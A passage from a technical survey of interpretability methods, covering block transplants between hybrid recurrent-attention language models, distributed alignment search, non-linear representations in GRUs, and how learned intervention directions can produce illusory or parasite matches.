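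| Block from | Block to | Success of output transplant | Accuracy with block removed | Accuracy with only a linear map in its place | Accuracy with the other model's block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

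The comparison with a linear map shows that a fitted map alone did not solve the task. Inserting the other model's block with its recurrent outputs set to zero also failed, with accuracies of 0.18 to 0.28. The recurrent computation itself therefore carries over between two different types of recurrent layer, in models that different companies trained separately.

The last row is weaker. For that row, Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy just after layer 19 so that later readers could not compensate, and the intact model scored 0.75. The Granite blocks recovered only a little of the accuracy lost through removal. One reason may be that Granite 4.0 7B splits the computation across two Address blocks with a softmax layer between them, and the replacement omitted that layer.

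This is stronger evidence that two networks share a step than finding similar-looking parts in them, because one part can replace the other. But the result covers only one simple task, and both families combine recurrent and softmax layers around a residual stream.

### When one block is no longer enough

Blocks are not the right unit in every hybrid model either. In Granite 4.0 7B, transplanting only the first Address block moved the first reader's attention to the other entry but changed just 3% to 6% of answers, because a second reader still followed the original question. Transplanting both blocks changed 90% to 100%, depending on the prompt format.

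The choice of unit also changes the answer in larger Qwen3.5 models. In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one Address block guides three readers, and transplanting it redirects 70% to 100% of answers. In the 27-billion-parameter model, no single block can redirect the answer, but transplanting five blocks together redirects 98% of answers. Removing all five leaves accuracy at 1.00. Testing that model one block at a time, by removal or transplant, would therefore miss the Address function.

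### A coarser unit in the same kind of model

A different unit can also make the recurrent layers look irrelevant to retrieval. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) intervened on everything a model remembers from its context. After Qwen3.5-4B or another hybrid, Falcon-H1-3B, read a context, they kept only the recurrent states or only the attention layers' cache, which stores a separate record of each token. The model then read the question as usual.

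With only the cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items. With only the recurrent states, accuracy fell to zero. When told to answer in a particular language, the models complied 70% to 80% as well as usual with only the recurrent states, and almost never with only the cache. Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent states from another. The answer took its content from the first context and its language from the second in at least 99% of cases.

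Recurrent layers could still have helped with lookup in the experiment by Afendulev and colleagues. The intervention came before the question, so the recurrent layers read the question normally and could still work out which entry to look up, which is the role Zeng and colleagues found for them. The two results are compatible because the interventions differ in time as well as in size.

### Could an exhaustive sweep have found the same units?

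Both main studies used a general operation, but knowledge of the architecture suggested where to apply it. Arora and colleagues turned to the convolution because two successful architectures had one. Zeng and colleagues grouped layers by the position of softmax attention. A fair objection is that nobody needs such knowledge if a computer can test every unit.

The reply is somewhat persuasive for the blocks. Testing every subset of Qwen3.5-9B's 24 recurrent layers would take about 17 million experiments, but its 32 layers contain only 528 runs of consecutive layers, including the Address block. A researcher who knew only the order of the layers could have tested all 528 runs and looked for the shortest one that redirects the answer.

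Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) show in *The Key Handoff* that an even simpler sweep can work. In twelve hybrid models and transformers, they replaced the whole residual stream at the last token, at the input to each layer in turn. The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this covers the output of a whole block even if the experimenter doesn't know where the block begins.

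The sweep needed carefully designed prompts, because a transplant can redirect an answer in several ways. In the prompts of Zeng and colleagues, the source and the base have the same dictionary, so carrying over the key and carrying over the finished answer lead to the same output. Zeng and colleagues could separate the two by checking where the reader attends. Kale and colleagues separated them by using two different stories:

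- In the source, the ball belongs to Alice, and the 14th fact places Alice in the office. The question is where the ball is.
- In the base, Alice is in the garden, the 14th fact places Bob in the kitchen, and Carol is in the hall. The question concerns a different object.

If the model outputs "office" after the transplant, the activation carried the finished answer. "Garden" means that it carried the key "Alice", and "kitchen" means that it carried the position of the fact. "Hall" is a control.

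In every model, the effect of the key was largest just before a layer with attention, and fell across that layer as the effect of the finished answer rose. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of that rise, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. So a sweep that treated all layers alike found the same pattern that Zeng and colleagues describe, in which recurrent layers supply the key and attention looks up the answer.

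To find which layers had written the key into the residual stream, Kale and colleagues had to swap the outputs of individual recurrent layers, because the sweep could not show this. One Granite model relied mainly on a single layer, while Nemotron-H spread the key over several.

A sweep also misses values not on its list. Recurrent layers keep a memory separate from the residual stream, and some of these layers come after the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues replaced these memories with ones from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the new place against the old one by 1.3 to 2.7. It rarely changed the model's first choice, so a test that counted only right answers, like the one Afendulev and colleagues used for retrieval, could have missed the effect.

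The Mamba convolution is a similar case. A sweep over every node in a complete computational graph would reach its output, provided the software made it available. But the researcher would still have to choose the token position and work out what a success at the next key meant. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also ran automated circuit searches on Mamba, but people still had to interpret the parts, as they did with ACDC on transformers. To learn that layer 39 shifts names by one token, they had to patch the parts of its convolution separately, and they knew about those parts from the layer's equations.

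Researchers who have the code for a new architecture should also have its equations, even if an AI system designed it. They could see from the equations whether a layer contains a convolution or keeps a separate memory. This would give them a reasonable list of units to try, but they would lack the earlier findings that led Arora and colleagues to suspect the convolution.

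## Assumptions about how a network encodes information

A new architecture's equations show where the network stores its values, but not how those values encode information. DAS with rotations assumes that the network encodes variables in linear subspaces. Allowing any invertible map would assume less about an unstudied network, so it might seem more cautious.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information. Without one, the map between algorithm and network is unrestricted, and under mild conditions such a map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. A perfect match then gives no information about how the network works.

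### How an unrestricted map matches any algorithm

The theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Every layer is input-injective. Two different inputs never produce the same activations there, so the activations identify the input.
3. Every layer is strictly output-surjective. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network prefer that answer to all others, whether or not any input produces that setting.
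4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions requires attention heads or any other transformer component. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights is input-injective with probability 1, if its activations are exact real numbers. Computers have limited precision, so a recurrent state of fixed size can take only finitely many values and cannot be different for every possible text, though it could still be different for every text in an experiment.

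The proof constructs the map. For the three-shape version of hierarchical equality, which has 81 possible inputs, a map for Y1 (whether the left pair matches) could work as follows:

1. Number the inputs from 1 to 81. Each input gives a different activation, so the map can recover the number from the activation.
2. Store this number in every coordinate of the re-expressed activation. Reserve one coordinate for Y1 and leave another unassigned. The number in Y1's coordinate identifies an input, which determines the value of Y1.
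3. Swap Y1's coordinate. If the base is input 17 and the source is input 42, the re-expressed activation changes from (17, 17) to (42, 17).
4. Work out what the algorithm predicts. The number 42 gives the new value of Y1, and 17 gives everything else.
5. Pick an activation that makes the network output this prediction, and define the map so that its inverse turns (42, 17) into that activation. Output-surjectivity guarantees that one exists.

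The map must be invertible, so every combination needs its own activation. Of the 6,561 combinations, 81 pair an input with itself and must return the original activation, which is why the network must solve the task. The other 6,480 need activations that no input produces. There are always enough of these, because a small enough change to a suitable activation leaves the network's answer the same. If the algorithm has variables at several layers, the proof repeats the construction at each layer.

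In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm in steps 4 and 5. The network supplies only a distinct label for each input and a way to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from data.

A much simpler map can also supply a missing computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that computes Y1 and the final answer directly from the inputs, without computing Y2 (whether the right pair matches). Y2 is True exactly when Y1 and the answer agree, so an invertible map can re-express the pair (Y1, answer) as (Y1, Y2). Suppose Y1 is True and the answer is False, which makes Y2 False. If a researcher changes Y1 to False and leaves Y2 alone, the inverse map changes the answer to True, as the algorithm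 with two comparisons predicts. The circuit passes every test of this kind, even though Y2 was created by the map.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps. They repeated the hierarchical equality experiment on an MLP with three layers of 16 neurons, using three classes of map: whole neurons, rotations and reversible networks. A reversible network is a neural network in which every step has an exact inverse. It becomes more flexible as it gets wider or deeper.

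IIA for the algorithms that compare pairs of objects fell in the third layer when the map was a rotation, as in the first DAS experiments, but was nearly perfect in all three layers when the map was a ten-layer reversible network. Where the comparisons appeared to take place therefore depended on the class of map.

Flexible maps also worked on MLPs with random weights. The best reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The test inputs were new random vectors, so the maps had not simply memorised each input.

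One algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% IIA under every class of map. Sutter and colleagues found no evidence that the MLP had lost this information, since no two inputs in samples of 1.28 million gave the same activation. The map also reached over 99% IIA on its training data when trained on only 1,000 examples, but it could not exceed 55% on the full training set. They conclude that the reversible network was probably too small to learn the complicated map that the theorem guarantees. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn the required interventions, but that is true only of this algorithm.

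The second task was name completion. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, although neither had learned the task.

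The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these networks. A map can still score perfectly on them, because IIA is computed only from the patched runs. The map only has to produce an activation that leads to the right answer after each swap, even if the network's ordinary answers are wrong.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Reversible networks with one or two layers succeeded only later in training, and rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The highest achievable score barely changed, but the map needed to reach it became simpler as the model learned. This suggests that the complexity of the map is more informative than the score alone.

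The most direct evidence comes from networks whose algorithm Sutter and colleagues chose. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each compare two vectors. This is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", but the two formulas have different intermediate variables. The researchers trained one MLP to encode the variables of the first formula in its second layer, and another to encode those of the second. From that layer on, rotations gave an IIA of about 1.00 for the formula each MLP was trained to encode. For the other formula, they gave about 0.75 in the first MLP and 0.65 in the second. With flexible maps, both formulas had almost perfect IIA in both MLPs.

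In this test, only the simpler maps distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one. But the training forced each variable into its own group of neurons, which is a special case of a linear encoding, so the test favoured rotations. The result doesn't show that rotations would identify the right algorithm in a network that encodes its variables non-linearly.

### A memory that rotations miss

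Some recurrent networks use a non-linear code. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 30, and then repeat them. Just before the network starts repeating, its recurrent state is its only record of the input, so the state must contain the whole sequence. Networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

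The smallest networks used the same directions for every position and distinguished positions by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reads it one layer at a time. It contradicts the natural hypothesis that each position has its own linear subspace, so that changing one subspace changes one token.

Suppose there are two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and each position's contribution is 0.4 times as large as the previous one's. The sequence "A B A" becomes

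1·(1, 0) + 0.4·(0, 1) + 0.16·(1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4)

The network can then read the sequence back:

1. The first coordinate is the largest, so the network outputs A. It receives this A as its next input and subtracts 1·(1, 0), which leaves (0.16, 0.4).
2. The second coordinate is now the largest, so it outputs B and subtracts 0.4·(0, 1), which leaves (0.16, 0).
3. It outputs A.

This works for any sequence if the scaling factor is below 0.5, because the later contributions then add up to less than the current one. With a factor of 0.4, they add up to at most two thirds of it.

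Suppose a researcher wants to change only the last token, turning "A B A" into "A B B". The state should become (1, 0.56). A source sequence such as "B A B" also ends in B, and its state is (0.4, 1.16). Replacing the original state's first coordinate with the source's gives (0.4, 0.4), and replacing the second gives (1.16, 1.16). Choosing another direction doesn't help, because any direction that responds to a token in third place responds more strongly to the same token in first or second place. The right intervention subtracts 0.16·(1, 0) and adds 0.16·(0, 1), which gives (1, 0.56).

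Csordás and colleagues tested three interventions. One used a version of DAS to find a subspace for each position. Another looked for subspaces that each hold a pair of neighbouring tokens, which would help a network that sees its own last output work out the next one. The third, the onion intervention, learned a vector for each token and a rule for how the vector's size depends on position. The table shows how often the network produced the intended sequence after each intervention.

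| Size of the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

One explanation for this pattern is that giving every token its own direction at every position would take 270 directions, which are hard to fit into 64 numbers, while the onion code needs only 30 directions.

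To check whether the zeros arose because DAS doesn't work on such small networks, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that don't receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, and so can't remove tokens from their state one at a time. In the GRUs with a state of 64 numbers, the subspaces for pairs worked 95% of the time, so DAS could find linear codes at this size when they existed.

A more flexible method would not necessarily have found the encoding. A linear probe trained to read the whole sequence from the 64-number state got 1% of sequences right, and a non-linear MLP probe got 4%. A probe that removed one token at a time, as the network does, got 97%. Csordás and colleagues got the idea for this probe after noticing that all the gates in a small network closed gradually and together as it read the sequence. In the large networks, different gates closed sharply at different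 positions.

The onion intervention also worked on the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, but this doesn't show that they store tokens by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues think the intervention can imitate the effect of the large networks' gates by combining different rates of decay. The evidence for the onion code is stronger in the small networks because the linear interventions failed there and the gates showed the expected pattern.

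### How common non-linear codes are

The onion code is convenient for repeating a sequence in order, but it doesn't let a network look up an arbitrary item. Csordás and colleagues found it only in small GRUs and don't know whether it would be useful for more realistic tasks. They suspect, but did not test, that transformers and state space models could learn it too, because a large language model has to fit a huge number of features into a relatively small residual stream.

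Researchers have used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and many other tasks in pretrained language models. This is good evidence that linear codes are common, but weaker evidence that all codes are linear, because linear methods would have missed any others. Geiger and colleagues write that they know of no causal variable encoded non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

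Some apparent counterexamples depend on what "linear" means. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle doesn't fit in a single direction, but it does lie in a two-dimensional subspace, which DAS could still swap as a whole. A transformer trained on the board game Othello seemed to encode the board non-linearly, but later work found linear representations in models of this kind.

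*Parasite Features* (2026) cites a growing number of studies suggesting that some representations in language models do not fit the linear hypothesis. It recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, although it found that flexibility makes spurious matches more likely.

There is less evidence about recurrent language models. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could change a name in Mamba by subtracting one average vector and adding another, as expected if the code is linear. But they edited the input of the state space module, and the recurrent state may encode names differently. The onion intervention also adds and subtracts one vector per token, so the success of such an edit does not by itself rule out a magnitude code.

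### Choosing a map for an unfamiliar architecture

A low IIA with rotations may mean that the network doesn't use the proposed variable, or that it uses a code like the one in the small GRUs. If a flexible map gives a high IIA, either the network or the map itself may be computing the variable. A researcher who gives up the assumption of linearity therefore has no principled way to decide how much complexity in the map a better score justifies, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma.

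They recommend deciding case by case. Rotations may be the right choice if there is reason to believe that a network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh the score against the complexity of the map. For a familiar transformer, earlier successes with linear methods can be a reason to expect linear encoding. For a new kind of memory, the researcher would probably have to look for a reason in the architecture itself, as Csordás and colleagues did when they examined the gates.

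One way to manage the trade-off is to limit or penalise complexity. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, since a complex enough probe can memorise the answers instead of reading them from the activations. They tried measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the information needed to describe it. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled this debate.

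The effect of any penalty on complexity also depends on how simplicity is measured. For a state of 64 numbers, the onion intervention has 30 token vectors and four scaling parameters per coordinate, or 2,176 learned numbers. A rotation of the same state has 2,016 degrees of freedom, not counting the choice of which coordinates belong to which position. A penalty on the number of parameters would treat the two almost equally. A general-purpose reversible network might need many more parameters to express the same onion code, so the penalty could rule out the correct explanation.

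Plotting the score against the map's complexity at least shows the trade-off. In Sutter and colleagues' Pythia experiments, IIA with rotations rose along with the model's accuracy. They find it intuitive to read this as support for a linear encoding, but they cannot justify that formally. IIA with rotations was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

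### Controls with untrained networks

Another reply is to fit the same class of map to an untrained network of the same design, where a match cannot come from a learned algorithm. This control is especially useful for a new architecture because it requires no earlier findings about how such networks work. For name completion, the flexible map scored perfectly both before and after training, so its score is not evidence of a learned algorithm. The rotations' score remains informative because they came close to a perfect match only after training.

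However, subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's can mislead, because the difference can reflect how easy the activations are to separate. In the two smallest Pythia models, flexible maps scored higher before training than after. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations come to point in similar directions late in training, making it harder for the map to tell inputs apart. A recurrent network with random weights might similarly lose early tokens from its state and score badly for that reason alone.

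A low score is also ambiguous, because training may fail to find a good map even when one exists. In some runs, IIA stayed low for thousands of training steps and then rose suddenly. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random seeds. In one that had learned the task, they found no good match even with a flexible map, and they attribute this mainly to poor training of the map. If researchers stopped training the map too early on an untrained network, they would wrongly conclude that the network had passed the control.

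Networks with a known algorithm provide a stricter control, as in the experiment with the two equivalent formulas. Researchers could train small networks of a new design to use one algorithm and check which maps rule out the alternatives. The result would be most relevant to larger networks that encode their variables in the same way, but researchers don't yet know whether they do.

### Testing the explanation on new inputs

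The theorem's construction looks up each input, so a natural test is to try the map on inputs that weren't used to fit it. In the main name-completion experiment, the test sentences were new, but many of the names in them had appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names for training and testing. The flexible map no longer worked on the randomly initialised model, but it still gave a perfect IIA on the trained one, where a rotation also gave a reasonably high IIA.

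Changing the names exposed a false match that new sentences had not. Boundless DAS on an untrained version of Alpaca had failed in a similar way when the price range or the instructions changed. To expose a false match, new inputs must differ from the original ones in a way that the map could have exploited.

Testing on new examples of the same kind may not be enough to detect a wrong algorithm. In the test with two equivalent formulas, all the test vectors were new, but the wrong formula still scored nearly perfectly with the flexible maps. A map can learn a general rule for imitating the wrong algorithm, and it will then also work on new inputs to which that rule applies.

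Geiger and colleagues base their response to the theorem on generalisation. They compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that a loose enough definition makes it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. One answer was to require that the system's parts affect one another in the same way as the computation's parts. The theorem shows that even this causal requirement is too weak if one can divide the system into parts in any way.

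They accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map gives a researcher precise control over the network's behaviour in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that a network can implement an algorithm that doesn't explain its behaviour. People usually want an explanation to also predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training.

For example, suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those results agree. If the child does this by making two comparisons, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces, so the intermediate variable must take the right value for arrows too. We have reason to expect this if the map from brain states to that variable follows how the child actually processes objects, but not if the map is contrived.

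Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this criterion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct on tasks that involved manipulating symbols, recalling knowledge and following instructions. One method checked whether the model's key causal variables were present for a given input, and another used the values of those variables. Both worked well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they did better than methods that used features without regard to their causal role.

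This supports the use of causal variables, but it doesn't show which maps to allow, because Huang and colleagues used only linear ones. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between tasks and between kinds of system, such as brains and artificial networks. If so, rotations could work well on transformers and still be the wrong maps for a new architecture.

### Inputs that nobody tested

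Even without a flexible map, an explanation can pass every available test and be wrong about the mechanism. Suppose a network copies one input, X1, through an intermediate value to its output and ignores its other input, X2. If X1 and X2 are equal in all the available data, a proposed algorithm that copies X2 instead will pass every test that uses this data.

This algorithm gives the right output on both inputs in the original data, (0, 0) and (1, 1). It also matches the network under interventions on the intermediate value, because setting that value to 1 makes the output 1 in both. But on the input (1, 0), the network outputs 1 and the algorithm predicts 0. The explanation was therefore wrong about what causes the output, and only an input outside the original data could show this.

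Explanations with limited scope are often useful, since a network may rely on a rule that works for typical inputs and fails on rare ones. Limiting this explanation to cases where X1 and X2 are equal would prevent the wrong prediction for (1, 0), but the explanation would still include the claim that X2 causes the output.

Testing more inputs helps but cannot remove the problem, because a second network could behave identically on any finite set of tests and differently on some other input. Generalising an explanation therefore also requires assuming that the network processes untested inputs in the same way as tested ones. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by testing inputs that separate causes which usually occur together, such as one with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, though in an unfamiliar network they may not know which causes those are.

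## Learned directions that pass the test for the wrong reason

Restricting DAS to linear maps prevents the arbitrary matches that unrestricted maps allow, but a linear intervention can still produce the predicted answers through a mechanism the network does not normally use. For a patch along a direction to work, the base and source activations must differ along it, and changing the activation along it must affect the output. If the network uses the direction to represent the variable, both conditions hold for that reason. But DAS can also create a direction that works by combining two unrelated ones, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that affects the output.

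### Switching on a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem on a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. Only h3 carries the input to the output. They call the direction of h1 disconnected, because h1 varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the direction of h2 dormant, because h2 could affect the output but is always 0.

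Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so their difference is (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the base activation gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The network outputs 2·2 + 1 = 5, the source's answer.

The patch had the same effect as patching h3 would have had, although h3 kept its base value. It worked because the difference in h1 changed h2, which never happens on an ordinary input.

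Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. In the name-completion circuit, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name so that the name-mover heads avoid it. The base and source inputs differed only in the order of the two names in the first sentence, so transferring the position signal should make the model prefer the wrong name. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and another in the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP, which is not part of the published circuit. In the table, a reduction of 100% removes the average preference for the right name, and a larger reduction reverses it.

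| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

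The matrix that follows the MLP's hidden activations turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of those activations cannot affect the rest of the model. The learned MLP direction lost most of its effect when its component in those dimensions was removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the three corresponding patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues have two further reasons to trust the residual-stream direction. It is close to the direction that most changes the name movers' attention (a cosine similarity of 0.78), and the S-inhibition heads write to it.

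They found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned. They expect such directions to exist in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

The same problem affects fact editing. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed a recalled fact only because they included a disconnected part. They also showed that a ROME edit is often nearly equivalent to intervening on one such direction. This would explain an earlier finding that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it.

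### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results illusions, but they acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel each other out. Patching the whole MLP would then have no effect because the changes to the two subspaces would cancel, while patching only one would reveal its contribution. They consider this unlikely because such a direction exists even with random weights and nearly exact cancellation would have to occur in many MLPs.

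Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, published a reply in 2024. According to *Parasite Features*, they argue that a network's real representation of a variable can lie partly in dimensions that later layers ignore, so an intervention can use those dimensions and still be faithful.

A simple example supports their point. Suppose a network stores a variable along (1, 1) and the next layer uses only the second coordinate. Half of the direction is disconnected, even though the network stores the variable along the full direction. But patching only the second coordinate would work just as well. In GPT-2 small's MLP, patching without the disconnected part reduced the logit difference by 13.5%, compared with 46.7% for the full direction. A disconnected part is therefore not a problem in itself, but it is suspicious if the patch's effect depends on it.

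### Linking two features the network keeps apart

The illusion in GPT-2 small depends on one direction that affects nothing and another that is normally inactive. *Parasite Features* shows that a false match can occur even when the network uses both directions, as long as it does not use one to control the other. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

In its main example, a language model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". An absurd hypothesis would be that a feminine subject makes the verb plural. If we add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, with no connection to later layers, the model behaves exactly as before, but a linear map can link this neuron to the direction that controls the verb.

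For a linear map, replacing one coordinate of the re-expressed activation changes the base activation to

h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

Here the map measures the difference between the two inputs along r and moves the activation along w, with r · w = 1. If the map is a rotation, r and w are equal. A general invertible linear map allows them to point in different directions and allows w to be long, which amplifies the change.

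Suppose an activation has two coordinates, gender and verb number. "Man" gives (−1, −1) and "woman" gives (1, −1). The model chooses a plural verb if the verb coordinate is above 0.5 and a singular one if it is below −0.5. Patching from "woman" into "man" has these effects:

- A rotation that uses (1, 1)/√2 moves the activation to (0, 0), which is not enough for a plural verb.
- A linear map with r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2) moves it to (1, 3), so the model chooses "are".

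*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists under three conditions:

1. **Separation by the feature.** Some direction divides the inputs into two groups, such as masculine and feminine subjects.
2. **Control of the output.** Some other direction determines the output once the activation is far enough along it.
3. **Tight groups.** The groups are far enough apart, compared with the variation within them, that one amplification factor works for all pairs. Swaps between groups must change the output, and swaps within a group must not.

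If the two directions are perpendicular, the factor λ by which the map amplifies the difference must satisfy

(m + t) / D < λ < g / s

where m is the largest size of the output coordinate on any input, t is the threshold, and g is the smallest distance between the two. D is the smallest difference between inputs from different groups, and s is the largest difference within a group. Suppose the gender coordinate varies by 0.1 in either direction around −1 and 1. Then D is 1.8 and s is 0.2, while m is 1 and both t and g are 0.5. Any λ between 0.83 and 2.5 works, including the 2 in the example.

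A similar theorem covers rotations, which cannot amplify a difference, so the groups must be further apart. Here D would have to exceed 3. Neither theorem involves a component specific to transformers.

### The carry in two-digit addition

*Parasite Features* uses maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. The intervention swaps one of those two between inputs. In Pythia-1B, such a map let the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Llama 3.1 8B, another let the topic of a review (food or entertainment) control whether the model called it positive or negative. When the two inputs differed in topic, the swap typically multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other by 37.

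The extra flexibility may not always be necessary, since rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps on the gender task in GPT-2 medium. The researchers didn't determine whether those rotations had found parasite features.

A parasite feature is more misleading when the proposed algorithm is plausible. The idea that gender controls verb number is implausible, and a model's ordinary answers refute it. But one plausible algorithm for two-digit addition adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately and carries 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9. With 27 + 64 = 91 as the base and 18 + 11 = 29 as the source, only the base has a carry, so swapping in the source's carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work could not find this carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

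Three further tests suggest that this success was false:

1. **Removing the plane.** The researchers removed the two coordinates that the linear map had used, and the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average.
2. **Mapping the plane.** They moved activations to points throughout the plane and recorded how each move changed the answer. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but moving along this diagonal did not change the answer. Moving along the perpendicular diagonal did, by 10 in either direction. When they did the same for real agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.
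3. **Asking for other effects.** They trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9 instead of 10. Every map worked at least 96.6% of the time.

The last result is especially damaging because no sensible addition algorithm uses the carry to change an answer by 3. The method would therefore have succeeded whether or not the model used the carry to change the answer by 10. Llama may still compute a carry, perhaps in a non-linear form, but this intervention is not evidence that it does.

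### When part of an activation does more than the whole

The size of an effect can also reveal a problem. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, replacing the activation only along the direction found by DAS changed the answer more than replacing the whole activation did, even though Makelov and colleagues had good reasons to consider that direction faithful. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole.

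Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output measure, which shows how sensitive the output is to each coordinate. For small changes, the effect of a patch is approximately the dot product of w with the change it makes. If a researcher divides Δ into perpendicular parts, their effects add up:

w · Δ = w · Δ_part + w · Δ_rest

The part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has a negative effect, meaning that it moves the answer back towards the base.

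For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Replacing the whole activation has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w is about (0.92, 0.38), and patching along it adds (0.85, 0.35), which has an effect of about 1.21. The rest of Δ, (0.15, −0.35), has an effect of −0.21. The effect of patching is larger because it also moves the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. If w were (0, 1) instead, replacing the whole activation would have no effect, but patching along (1, 1)/√2 would have an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this illusion.

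How far a part can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between the average change in the activation and the direction that affects the answer. If all pairs share that direction, the largest possible ratio is

(1 + 1/cos θ) / 2

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle just before the output, mostly for tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3.

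### Changing what DAS aims for

DAS uses its training objective to select among the effects that the network makes possible. The objective is normally cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a direction makes the predicted answer more likely, even after the direction's effect exceeds that of the whole activation.

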